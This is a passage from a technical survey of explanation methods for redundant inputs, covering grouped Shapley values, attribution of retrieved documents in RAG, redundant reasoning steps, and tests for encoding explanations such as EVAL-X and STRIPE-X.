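for N observations. With 20 topics and 10,000 observed words, each extra cluster adds about 0.0014 bits of apparent information. A split that raises the measured information by less than this is probably fitting noise. The result is the largest number of clusters that the data can support, which, as Still and Bialek stress, need not be the true number.

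A threshold on a tree built from correlations or the MIC does not control the loss in the same way, because these measures capture only dependence among the inputs. In the earlier example of a lender's model that subtracts spending from income, the two features join at a height of only 0.1, so even a low threshold can group them. If both are normally distributed with the same variance, their sum is independent of their difference, and replacing them with the sum loses all the information about the output.

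An analyst who replaces each group with its sum or average can test several thresholds directly. For each threshold, the analyst trains a predictor on the sums or averages and compares its error on new data with that of a predictor trained on all the features. A reasonable choice is then the smallest number of groups that keeps the increase in error acceptable.

This check is unnecessary for GroupShapley, where choosing the threshold instead means balancing detail against the speed and stability described earlier. Miroshnikov and colleagues treat the tree as a set of nested groupings, one for each threshold, and allow the threshold to reflect the features' dependence, their meaning, or both.

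### Groups as terms of a polynomial

The Sum-of-Parts paper (You et al.) counts groups differently. By its theorem, mentioned earlier, a polynomial with m terms needs at most m groups, each containing the features multiplied together in one term.

The number of groups that preserve the relevant information can be much larger or much smaller than the number of sums needed to preserve it. The table compares the two numbers for three functions f of ten normally distributed features. Each dataset also has one irrelevant feature, and Y indicates whether f is positive.

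| Function | Theorem 3 | Smallest sufficient set plus one | Fewest groups if each becomes a sum | Groups for the polynomial f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = x1, with x2 to x10 exact copies of x1 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| f = x1 + … + x10, all independent | 11 | 11 | 2 | 10 |
| f = x1 × … × x10, all independent | 11 | 11 | 11 | 1 |

If each group is reduced to a sum, ten independent features that the function adds together can share one group, although none of them repeats another. Ten features that it multiplies together must stay in separate groups. In Sum-of-Parts, those multiplied features form a single group because the group keeps their individual values. The polynomial count also depends on how a model uses copies. A model that averages the ten copies has ten terms, although it makes the same predictions on real data as a model that reads only x1.

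Photographs have no known number of terms, so You and colleagues tested Sum-of-Parts on ImageNet-S with 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 groups. Performance improved up to five groups and then levelled off. With two groups, the error rate was 6 percentage points higher than with five. The backbone network runs once per group, so using five groups instead of 20 cuts its computation to about a quarter.

The levelling off at five may partly reflect the size of the groups. Each one contains 20% of the image, so the backbone receives at most 40% of the image from two groups but can receive all of it from five if they do not overlap. Repeating the test with larger and smaller groups would show whether five is the number of useful parts in a typical photograph or just the number needed to cover it.

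## Repeated evidence in the text given to language models

When a language model answers a question from supplied documents, the words, sentences and passages in its input often repeat each other. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds documents related to the question and adds them to the model's prompt. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) points out that documents found for the same question tend to overlap.

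One way to explain a model's answer is to delete part of the text and measure how likely the model is to give the same answer without it. Language models accept inputs of different lengths, so nothing has to replace the deleted passage. But deletion can change the meaning of the remaining text. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." If the second sentence is deleted, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie.

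### Two passages that state the same fact

Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ask about the weather in an invented country, Suvsambil. According to document A, the weather there is sunny, and according to document B, the sun is shining there today. Let v be 1 if the model can answer with the given documents and 0 if it cannot. Then v(none) = 0 and v(A) = v(B) = v(A and B) = 1.

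When two documents contain the same evidence, removing one doesn't change the model's output while the other remains, so leave-one-out gives each a score of 0. The Shapley value averages each document's contribution over both orders in which they can be added. The first document added contributes 1 and the second contributes 0, so each scores 1/2. Scored as a group, the two documents get 1.

A pairwise interaction score compares the joint effect with the separate effects:

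v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none) = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1

This is iSHAP's pair formula with the sign reversed. The negative score means that A and B are substitutes, since together they add less than the sum of what each adds alone. The table compares this case with three others.

| Relationship | v(A), v(B), v(A and B) | Leave-one-out | Shapley values | Pair score | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
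| Each states the answer | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | 1 | −1 |
| Each states half of the answer | ½, ½, 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 1 | 0 |
| The answer requires both | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | 1 | +1 |
| A states the answer, B contradicts it | 1, 0, 0 | 0, −1 | ½, −½ | 0 | −1 |

The Shapley values and the pair score are the same in the first three rows, so neither shows how the documents are related. The interaction score differs across these three rows but is the same in the first and last rows. An analyst should check that each passage works alone before treating the two as substitutes.

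The sign also depends on the paper. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026), which compares search programs instead of passages, uses positive values for redundancy.

Extra copies of the evidence weaken the measured interaction between A and B. If a third document with the same report of sunshine stays in the prompt, removing A, B or both has no effect, so their interaction is 0. The score averaged over random subsets of the other documents is −1/2 with three copies and −1/256 with ten.

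### Tokens, sentences or whole documents

The smallest unit is the token, a word or part of a word. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues work at this level in *TokenShapley* to trace specific items in an answer, such as numbers, years and names. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) ranks sentences by their Shapley values and uses the ranking to shorten the prompt. Nematov and colleagues score whole documents, which requires fewer model runs but doesn't show which sentence mattered.

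The simplest way to form groups is by position. Some methods score paragraphs first and then divide them into sentences or words. This keeps neighbouring words together but cannot group two sentences from different documents that state the same fact. If the first stage uses leave-one-out, both paragraphs containing the fact score 0, and the method may never divide either one further.

Grouping by meaning can join sentences from different documents, but similar sentences are not always substitutes. "Weather in Tentak is cloudy" closely resembles "Weather in Savrak is sunny", but only the second helps with a question about Savrak. An analyst can use similarity to find candidate pairs and the interaction score to test them.

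A program can also learn a mask that selects which text to keep, as L2X does with words or sentences. Like other sparse selectors, such a mask tends to leave out text that could substitute for the text it keeps.

### ContextCite fits a straight-line model

ContextCite usually treats sentences as units. It deletes each sentence with probability 1/2, measures the probability of the original answer, and repeats this at least 32 times. It then uses the lasso to predict the answer's log-odds based on which sentences were present, and scores each sentence by its coefficient.

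The lasso often keeps only one of two near-identical columns in a dataset. That problem does not arise here, because ContextCite deletes sentences independently, so even two identical sentences have different patterns of presence and absence. The difficulty is that a sum of separate effects cannot describe substitutes. Fitting such a sum directly to v in the weather example, without the log-odds or the lasso penalty, gives each document a coefficient of 1/2:

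| Documents present | Actual v | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.25 |
| A or B alone | 1 | 0.75 |
| A and B | 1 | 1.25 |

Each coefficient halves with every added copy of the fact, so ten copies get about 0.002 each, compared with 0.1 under the Shapley value. If no random deletion removes every copy, the sample also contains no evidence that the fact matters. With 32 deletions, the chance of this is 36% for five copies and 97% for ten.

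Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that their method fails when many sources contain the same information. They suggest setting aside a few deletions to test the method's predictions, but a small test would probably also miss the case where every copy is deleted.

The main tests of ContextCite used two language models and up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or outperformed leave-one-out and scores based on the models' internal attention. It worked less well on single words, possibly because words depend on each other more than sentences do. The 32 runs make an explanation take about 32 times as much computation as the answer, but they can run in parallel, and the same runs can be used to explain every statement in the answer.

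### Tests with duplicated documents

Nematov and colleagues tested several scores for ranking documents, using three language models and 100 questions from each of two datasets, with ten documents per question. They tried every way of removing two to five documents to find the set whose removal most reduced the probability of the original answer. They then checked how much of this set was among each score's top-ranked documents.

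On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, exact Shapley values found 70% to 80% of the documents and leave-one-out found 52% to 62%. ContextCite found 65% to 73% with 32 samples and 73% to 82% with 100. Computing the exact Shapley values required all 1,024 subsets of the documents.

Ranking documents by Shapley value can give the wrong set when documents overlap, even if the values are exact. Suppose A and B are copies that together contribute 1, and C separately contributes 0.6. The Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, so the top two documents are C and one copy. Removing them loses only 0.6 because the other copy remains, while removing both copies loses 1.

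Nematov and colleagues also wrote 20 questions for each of three relationships: duplicated, complementary and synergistic documents. Each prompt began with two useful documents, followed by eight useless ones. They ran each question twice, swapping the two useful documents the second time.

Among duplicated documents, the copy that came first consistently scored higher. Nematov and colleagues attribute this to position, but wording may also contribute. In their example about an elbow-touching greeting, the model's answer uses the phrasing of whichever document comes first. The score measures the probability of that exact answer, so the first document's score reflects its wording as well as its facts.

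**Complementary documents.** The methods identified both documents. Nematov and colleagues say that the documents' individual values cannot distinguish this case from duplication, because in both cases one document has a high value and the other a slightly lower one. The value of the two documents together should distinguish the two cases, as the interaction score does. The printed example is a weak test because the question asks which two functions a loom performs, and the model answers only that it "performs two functions", which requires neither description.

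For synergistic documents, all the methods favoured the one containing the final answer over the one needed to reach it, even after the swap. Nematov and colleagues consider this a failure. But if neither document helped alone, their exact Shapley values would be equal, so the document containing the answer must have been more useful by itself. In their example, it names an actor and gives her salary, and the other document adds only that she is the most popular actor.

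Asking the model which document it used takes less computation but is unreliable. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B to name the document whose removal would most change its decision on each of 200 questions. The model's choice matched the leave-one-out result on only 26% of them. Leave-one-out may be wrong in some of the mismatches, since duplicated documents can all score near zero and a minor document can then rank first.

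### MaxShapley assumes that sources are substitutes

Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) want search companies to pay publishers according to how much their pages contribute to an answer. In *MaxShapley*, a language model splits the answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources for one point is the highest support score in the set, so a second equally good source adds no value.

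This rule makes exact Shapley values easy to compute. If two sources support a point with scores of 0.6 and 0.9, each gets half of the first 0.6, and the stronger source also gets the remaining 0.3, for totals of 0.3 and 0.6. With m sources and n key points, the method needs about m × n short model calls, or fewer with batching, and never regenerates the answer.

The team tested the method on 295 questions with six sources each, after two people had relabelled which sources were relevant. On one of the three datasets, the overlap between the method's choices and the human labels was 0.88, where 1 is perfect. The method used 5.4% of the tokens needed to compute exact Shapley values.

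MaxShapley measures whether a source supports the answer, not whether the model used it. A source gets credit for a fact even if the model had already learned it in training. The maximum also cannot represent a point that two sources establish only together, unless the model splits it into separate points.

Splitting credit among copies creates a further problem for payments. If one publisher posts a fact on three pages and a rival posts it on one, the first publisher gets 3/4 of the credit. Treating each publisher's pages as a group, as groupShapley would, gives each publisher 1/2.

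Patel and colleagues also describe a version that rewards agreement between sources. When t sources fully support a point, the point's value becomes 1 + λ(t − 1), where λ is between 0 and 1, so two sources get (1 + λ)/2 each. This reward can be justified when the sources are independent, but they warn that copied articles would get it too and suggest removing duplicates or clustering sources first.

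### SPEX searches for interactions in long inputs

Testing every pair among 1,000 sentences would mean 499,500 interactions, and larger combinations would add far more. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid listing them by assuming that only a few matter. They write the model's output as a sum of terms, each of which depends on whether an odd or even number of features in some set is visible. This is a Fourier transform for yes-or-no inputs. For the weather example, with a and b equal to 1 when A and B are visible, it is

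v = ¾ − ¼(−1)ᵃ − ¼(−1)ᵇ − ¼(−1)ᵃ⁺ᵇ

The last term represents the interaction, and four times its coefficient is the score of −1. Without this term, the predictions are the straight-line values 0.25, 0.75 and 1.25.

SPEX chooses which features to delete using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals. The pattern of changes in the output identifies which features belong to an important term. At the paper's settings, SPEX takes about 3,840 × log₂ n model runs for n features, or roughly 38,000 for 1,000 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses about a tenth as many runs by fitting boosted trees to the model's outputs and extracting the interactions from the trees.

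In tests on reviews and question answering, SPEX predicted the effect of random deletions up to 20% better than single-feature scores. For a question with 128 sentences of context, the most important three-way interaction SPEX found consisted of the three sentences people had marked as necessary. In a photograph of a dog, SPEX found negative interactions between parts of the dog, which Kang and colleagues interpret as redundancy.

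The assumption that few terms matter fails when the text contains many copies of the same evidence. If any one of ten copies is enough to produce the output, the transform has 1,023 terms besides the constant, each with a coefficient of only −1/1,024. SPEX could easily miss them all. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when the output is not sparse in this way.

A check that needs less computation gives one number for the whole set of sources. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) takes the information that the sources give together and subtracts the sum of what each gives alone. This takes n + 1 model runs for n sources, all compared with the same baseline. Ten copies of a source that gives one unit of information score 1 − 10 = −9, and more copies make the score more negative. But redundancy and synergy can cancel, as in interaction information, and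 the score doesn't show which sources repeat each other.

The table applies each method's rule to copies of one fact, using v and ignoring sampling error and the lasso penalty.

| Method | Model runs for n passages | Two copies | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 0 each | 0 each |
| Exact Shapley value | 2ⁿ | 1/2 each | 1/10 each |
| ContextCite | 32 or more | 1/2 each | 1/512 each |
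| MaxShapley | About n per key point | 1/2 each | 1/10 each |
| SPEX, average pair interaction | About 3,840 × log₂ n | −1 | −1/256 |
| Together minus separately | n + 1 | −1 for the set | −9 for the set |

### Repeated steps in a model's reasoning

Language models also repeat themselves when they reason through a problem before answering. Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, look for steps that only repeat information about the final answer. Their method, SLIDER, takes the current step and all the earlier steps as two inputs and splits their information about the answer into redundant, unique and synergistic parts, using the BROJA measure. A step counts as repetitive if

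redundant part − η × (the larger of the step's unique part and the synergistic part) > 0

where η is at least 1. Because SLIDER compares each step only with earlier ones, it does not flag the first statement of a result. Deleting every flagged repetition therefore leaves the original in place, unlike a test that gives both copies a score of zero.

Probabilities can't be estimated from one solution to one problem, so SLIDER uses another language model to generate up to 50 versions with different numbers but the same steps. It converts each step and answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, sorts these lists into ten clusters, and counts how often the clusters occur together. Three variables have 1,000 possible combinations of clusters, so 50 versions leave most combinations empty and the estimates are unreliable.

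In one example, which used 1,000 versions, a model calculates how many hours a man runs each week. The fourth step gives the answer, and the fifth checks it by a different method. The table applies the formula to the paper's estimates for the fifth step, using the paper's value of η, 1.25.

| Clusters | Redundant | Unique to the fifth step | Synergistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.628 | 0.382 | 0.152 | 0.151 |
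| 15 | 0.710 | 0.462 | 0.223 | 0.133 |
| 20 | 0.699 | 0.565 | 0.242 | −0.008 |

With 20 clusters, the step no longer counts as repetitive, although Halder and colleagues describe the overall pattern as stable. The unique part should be zero in every row because the fourth step already states the answer. Its positive values come from information lost when SLIDER converts the text into clusters.

On a set of about 750 problems where annotators had marked redundant steps, SLIDER classified 61.9% of steps correctly, compared with 51.6% for a measure of text similarity and 48.4% for a measure of how much each step reduces the model's uncertainty. It took an average of 38 seconds per problem on this set and up to 609 seconds on competition mathematics.

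Longer reasoning contained more repetitive steps, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.95 on school mathematics problems. Some of this is expected because longer solutions usually have more steps. The correlations also use averages over groups of solutions with similar lengths, which hides variation between individual solutions.

Halder and colleagues then trained a smaller model on 1,000 problems, choosing one of two correct solutions to each. When they chose the less repetitive solution more often, the model's reasoning was shorter, and its accuracy stayed between 87.4% and 89.5%. A comparison with choosing the shorter solution would show whether measuring redundancy adds anything.

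## Testing whether a group explanation is right

A tester can compare an explanation's groups with groups built into simulated data, remove features to see whether the model reacts as the scores predict, check how much the scores change when the input or model changes slightly, or ask experts in the field. These tests measure different things, and redundant inputs can distort the results of each.

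### Comparing found groups with known ones

Imrie and colleagues introduced a group similarity score along with CompFS. It uses the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features that two groups share by the number that appear in at least one of them:

J(G, H) = |G ∩ H| / |G ∪ H|

For N true groups Gᵢ and K found groups Hⱼ, the score is

similarity = [ Σᵢ maxⱼ J(Gᵢ, Hⱼ) ] / max(N, K)

Suppose the true groups are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and a method finds {1, 2, 3} and {4}.

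| True group | J with {1, 2, 3} | J with {4} | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| {3, 4} | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The best matches add up to 7/6, and dividing by 2 gives a score of 0.58. Putting all four features in one group would score 0.50, and putting each in its own group would score 0.25. A list of all six possible pairs would include both true groups but score only 0.33, because the sum of 2 is divided by 6.

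One selected group can be the best match for several true groups. If the true groups are {1, 2} and {1, 3}, the single group {1, 2, 3} scores 0.67. Adding a second group of only irrelevant features leaves the score at 0.67, because there are still no more selected groups than true groups, so it helps that Imrie and colleagues also report the share of selected features that are wrong.

The score compares column numbers, not the information in the columns, so it counts a near-copy as a mistake. In the CompFS dataset with near-copies, the true groups were {1, 4} and {7, 10}, and x2 was a near-copy of x1. Finding {2, 4} instead of {1, 4} lowers the Jaccard index from 1 to 1/3. A selector called Stochastic Gates scored only 0.17 on this dataset, with 67% false discoveries. A single group containing the four true features and all eight of their near-copies would get the same figures, yet it might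 be a good answer for a biologist who wants every gene involved. The originals were identifiable, though, since gradient-boosted trees found all four with no false discoveries.

### Deleting and inserting features

On real data, nobody knows the true groups, so testers usually check the scores against the model. A deletion test removes the highest-scoring features first and measures how quickly the output falls. An insertion test starts with every feature hidden and reveals the highest-scoring ones first. If the scores are right, the output should rise quickly.

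The table compares the outputs of two models, f = 2x1 + 0.8x3 and g = x1 + x2 + 0.8x3, after features are deleted and replaced with either plausible values (conditional removal) or zeros. Feature x2 is a copy of x1, x3 is independent, and all features have mean 0. When every feature equals 1, both models output 2.8, and the conditional Shapley values of x1, x2 and x3 are 1, 1 and 0.8.

| Deleted | Plausible values, f or g | Zeros, f | Zeros, g |
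|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| x2 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| x3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| x1 and x2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

When plausible values replace the deleted features, deleting the top-ranked x1 changes nothing, while deleting the bottom-ranked x3 lowers the output by 0.8. The ranking therefore looks reversed, even though the Shapley values are correct. Deleting a second feature reduces the problem. The average output after one and two deletions is 1.8 when the copies go first and 2.0 when x3 goes first, so the correct ranking lowers the output more.

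Deletion and insertion tests can also rank explanations differently. Deleting the two copies, x1 and x2, leaves an output of 0.8, while deleting x1 and x3 leaves 2.0, so the list with both copies scores better on deletion. Revealing x1 and x2 raises the output from 0 to 2.0, while revealing x1 and x3 raises it to 2.8, so the list with only one copy scores better on insertion. A sparse selector that drops copies will therefore tend to do well on insertion and badly on deletion.

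Filling with zeros has the same drawback as marginal removal, because it creates impossible inputs such as (0, 1, 1), on which f and g differ. ROAR avoids unfamiliar inputs by training a new model on data with the selected features masked out. An explanation scores best when the remaining features no longer predict the output, so one that omits one copy of an important feature scores badly.

Deleting whole groups solves part of the problem. When x1 and x2 are deleted together, the output falls by 2 whichever model or filling the tester uses, and the copies never have different values. But if a third copy is in another group, deleting the pair still changes nothing under conditional removal. A blank patch in a photograph can be just as unfamiliar to the model as a blank pixel. Larger groups also tend to cause larger drops, so a fair comparison should delete the same number of features for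 each method. Effects can also cancel within a group, as in the earlier lending model that subtracts spending from income.

### Labels hidden in the choice of features

Methods that learn which features to select can pass a prediction test by encoding the prediction in their choice of features. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained L2X to explain handwritten digits by selecting a single pixel. Its second network, which receives only that pixel, predicted the right digit 96.0% of the time. The pixel's brightness carries little information about the digit, but its position can act as a code. The selector receives the whole image, identifies the digit and picks a different pixel for each one. The second network learns the code because the two networks train together.

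Copies make such a code easy to build. Let A and B be independent coins with values 0 and 1, let x1 and x2 both equal A, let x3 equal B, and let Y = 2A + B. A selector that may show only one feature can use this rule:

| A | B | Y | Feature shown | Value shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | x1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | x2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | x1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | x2 | 1 |

The feature's value reveals A, and the choice between the copies, x1 and x2, reveals B. A network that uses the rule can therefore predict Y perfectly, even though the explanation never includes x3, the only feature that contains B. Without the rule, the value of x1 or x2 predicts Y correctly only half the time.

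Putting x1 and x2 in a fixed group removes this code, because the selector can no longer switch between them. But the selector can still encode the class in its choice of group. For example, selecting one of ten sentences can distinguish up to ten classes. A method that also learns the shape of the groups for each input, as the Group Interpreter does, has far more codes available.

Jethani and colleagues prove that if the inputs determine the label and there are at least as many features as classes, a method that penalises each selected feature does best by selecting at most one feature. They also show that these methods tend to omit features that only determine which other features matter. For a patient with chest pain, for example, a blood test for heart damage may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. The method can select the right image but leave out the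 blood test. In three simulations with a feature of this kind, L2X selected it for 24% to 62% of inputs and INVASE for 38% to 47%.

### Tests for hidden labels

To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues propose EVAL-X, which evaluates the selected features with a separate network. This network is trained on random subsets of the features, where each feature is included with probability 1/2 regardless of the input, so it cannot learn a selector's code. Their explanation method, REAL-X, trains its predictor the same way. The table shows accuracy on the digits.

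| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The 11.4% for L2X is about what a classifier would get by always answering "1", the most common digit. One weakness of this test is that a network that usually sees about half of the 784 pixels during training almost never sees just one, so it may handle single-pixel inputs poorly. However, Jethani and colleagues found that EVAL-X gave results similar to those of separate models trained for each set of features.

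The problem remained on chest X-rays, where the methods selected blocks of pixels. L2X distinguished enlarged hearts from normal ones with 75.0% accuracy using its own predictor but 54.0% under EVAL-X. Guessing would give about 50%.

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines the problem precisely. Let E be 1 when the method selects a particular set of features and 0 otherwise. The explanation is encoding if E provides information about the label Y beyond what the values of the selected features provide. In the example with copies, anyone who knows x1 = 0 can infer B from the method's choice of x1.

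One example uses three fair coins, a, b and c, to compare tests. When c = 1, Y matches a 90% of the time, and when c = 0, it matches b 90% of the time. One explanation shows a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, but never shows c. It gets the best possible score on both ROAR and a related test called FRESH, because the two coins left over give no information about Y.

EVAL-X can be calculated here as the average logarithm of the probability that the shown values give to the correct label. Puli and colleagues' own test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty:

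STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (information about Y hidden in the choice)

The hidden information is the conditional mutual information between E and Y given the shown values. The table uses natural logarithms and α = 20, the value used in the paper's experiments.

| Features shown | EVAL-X | Hidden information | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| a or b, depending on c | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
| Always a | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
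| Always c | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| c, together with a or b | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

In the first row, a alone matches Y 70% of the time, because half of the time Y depends on the other coin. The EVAL-X score is therefore 0.9 × ln 0.7 + 0.1 × ln 0.3 = −0.44. The best explanation, in the last row, is a group of two features that work together. If the method may show only one coin, EVAL-X scores the encoding explanation higher than either non-encoding one, while STRIPE-X ranks it last.

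An explanation that does not encode scores at least −H(Y), which is −0.69 for a fair coin. A lower score therefore proves encoding, but a higher score does not rule it out. Puli and colleagues prove that for any encoding explanation and any non-encoding one, the non-encoding one scores higher when α is large enough. The α required depends on how much information is hidden, so no single value works for every case, and a large α also magnifies errors in estimating the hidden information.

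STRIPE-X detected encoding in REAL-X, which was designed to prevent it. In a test with images made of four patches, the colour of one patch determined which of two animal photographs set the label. When REAL-X was limited to one patch, it always selected the photograph that set the label and never the colour patch.

The language model Llama 3 behaved similarly. Puli and colleagues gave it short reviews containing one adjective for the reviewer's day and one for a movie. Some reviews ended with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They asked the model to list every word it had relied on. For more than 70% of the reviews, it listed the adjective that described the movie but not the sentence that determined which adjective that was. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78.

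### Limits on how far scores can move

Even an honest explanation is of little use if a tiny change in the input or the model produces a very different one. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, derive upper limits on these changes. For Shapley values and leave-one-out with d features,

change in scores between two models ≤ 2√d × largest difference between the models' outputs

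change in scores between two inputs ≤ 2√d × (L + 2BM) × distance between the inputs

The change in scores is the length of the vector of differences. L is the maximum rate at which the model's output can change, and B is the output's maximum size. M measures how quickly the plausible values of the hidden features change as the visible features change. The term 2BM disappears under marginal removal.

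Redundancy makes M large. For two normally distributed features with correlation ρ, the paper's formula gives M = ½√(2ρ/(1 − ρ²)). M is 0 for independent features, 1.5 at a correlation of 0.9 and 5.0 at 0.99, and it grows without limit as the features approach exact copies.

For g groups, the same limits hold with √g in place of √d. With 50 features in five groups, replacing 2√d with 2√g lowers the factor from 14.1 to 4.5, although part of the reduction comes from having fewer scores. Lin and colleagues add that the limit for input changes may also be tighter because the calculation reveals only whole groups, so it involves fewer sets of features, and the outputs for those sets may change more slowly. If the groups are independent, M is 0 however strongly the features within a group depend on each other.

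The largest difference between two models is measured only over real data under conditional removal, but over all possible inputs under marginal removal. This matches earlier results by Miroshnikov and colleagues. Lin and colleagues confirmed it with two logistic models that relied on different copies of the same feature.

Lin and colleagues call their limits conservative, and the changes in their experiments were often much smaller than those limits. A stable explanation can also be wrong, since a method that gives every feature a score of 0 is perfectly stable. It is therefore useful to also scramble the model's parameters layer by layer and check that the explanation changes. Removal-based explanations passed this check on a network that predicts wine quality, and they changed faster than explanations from two gradient-based methods.

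### Experts' groups and people's judgements

Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024), in *The FIX Benchmark*, test whether groups match the features that experts use. The benchmark has six datasets:

| Dataset | Examples | Experts' features |
|---|---|---|
| Maps of matter in the universe | 110,000 | Voids and clusters |
| Simulated light from supernovae and other sources | 7,848 | Steady trends within a wavelength |
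| Politeness in several languages | 22,800 | Categories of words |
| Emotion in Reddit comments | 58,000 | Words with similar emotional tone |
| Chest X-rays | 28,868 | Anatomical structures |
| Gallbladder surgery | 1,015 | Organs |

For the X-rays and surgery images, experts marked the structures, and a found group's alignment is its highest Jaccard index with any marked structure. For the other four datasets, experts helped design a formula that rates each group's alignment. Each feature's score is the average alignment of the groups that contain it, or 0 if no group does, and the FIXScore is the average of these scores over all features. In the earlier example, {1, 2, 3} has an alignment of 2/3 and {4} has 1/2, so the FIXScore is (3 × 2/3 + 1/2)/4 = 0.625.

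Repeating a perfect set of groups does not raise the score. But the experts' groups score 1 only if they cover every feature. If the only marked structure fills 40% of an image, a group that matches it exactly scores 0.4, because the other 60% of the pixels get 0. A single group containing the whole image also scores 0.4, because every pixel has an alignment of 0.4.

Jin and colleagues found that common ways of forming groups matched the experts' features poorly. A poor match does not necessarily mean the explanation is wrong. If a model predicts disease from a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, an accurate explanation should highlight the label, even though radiologists would not mark it as anatomy.

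People can also judge the explanations directly. Jethani and colleagues asked two radiologists to rank four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best. INVASE had 2.85, and L2X came last with 3.57. The study did not test whether the explanations improved the radiologists' own diagnoses.

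Readers do not know a selector's code, so their judgements can expose some forms of encoding, but not all. Puli and colleagues give the example of a review that calls the reviewer's day "terrible" and the movie "not great". A selector can recognise from "not great" that the review is negative but show only "terrible", because that word signals a bad review more strongly. A reader would then guess the sentiment correctly from a word that does not describe the movie.

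Tests in which people use explanations to do a real task are rare. Jin and colleagues cite a review of more than 50 language datasets that found only four suitable for such tests.
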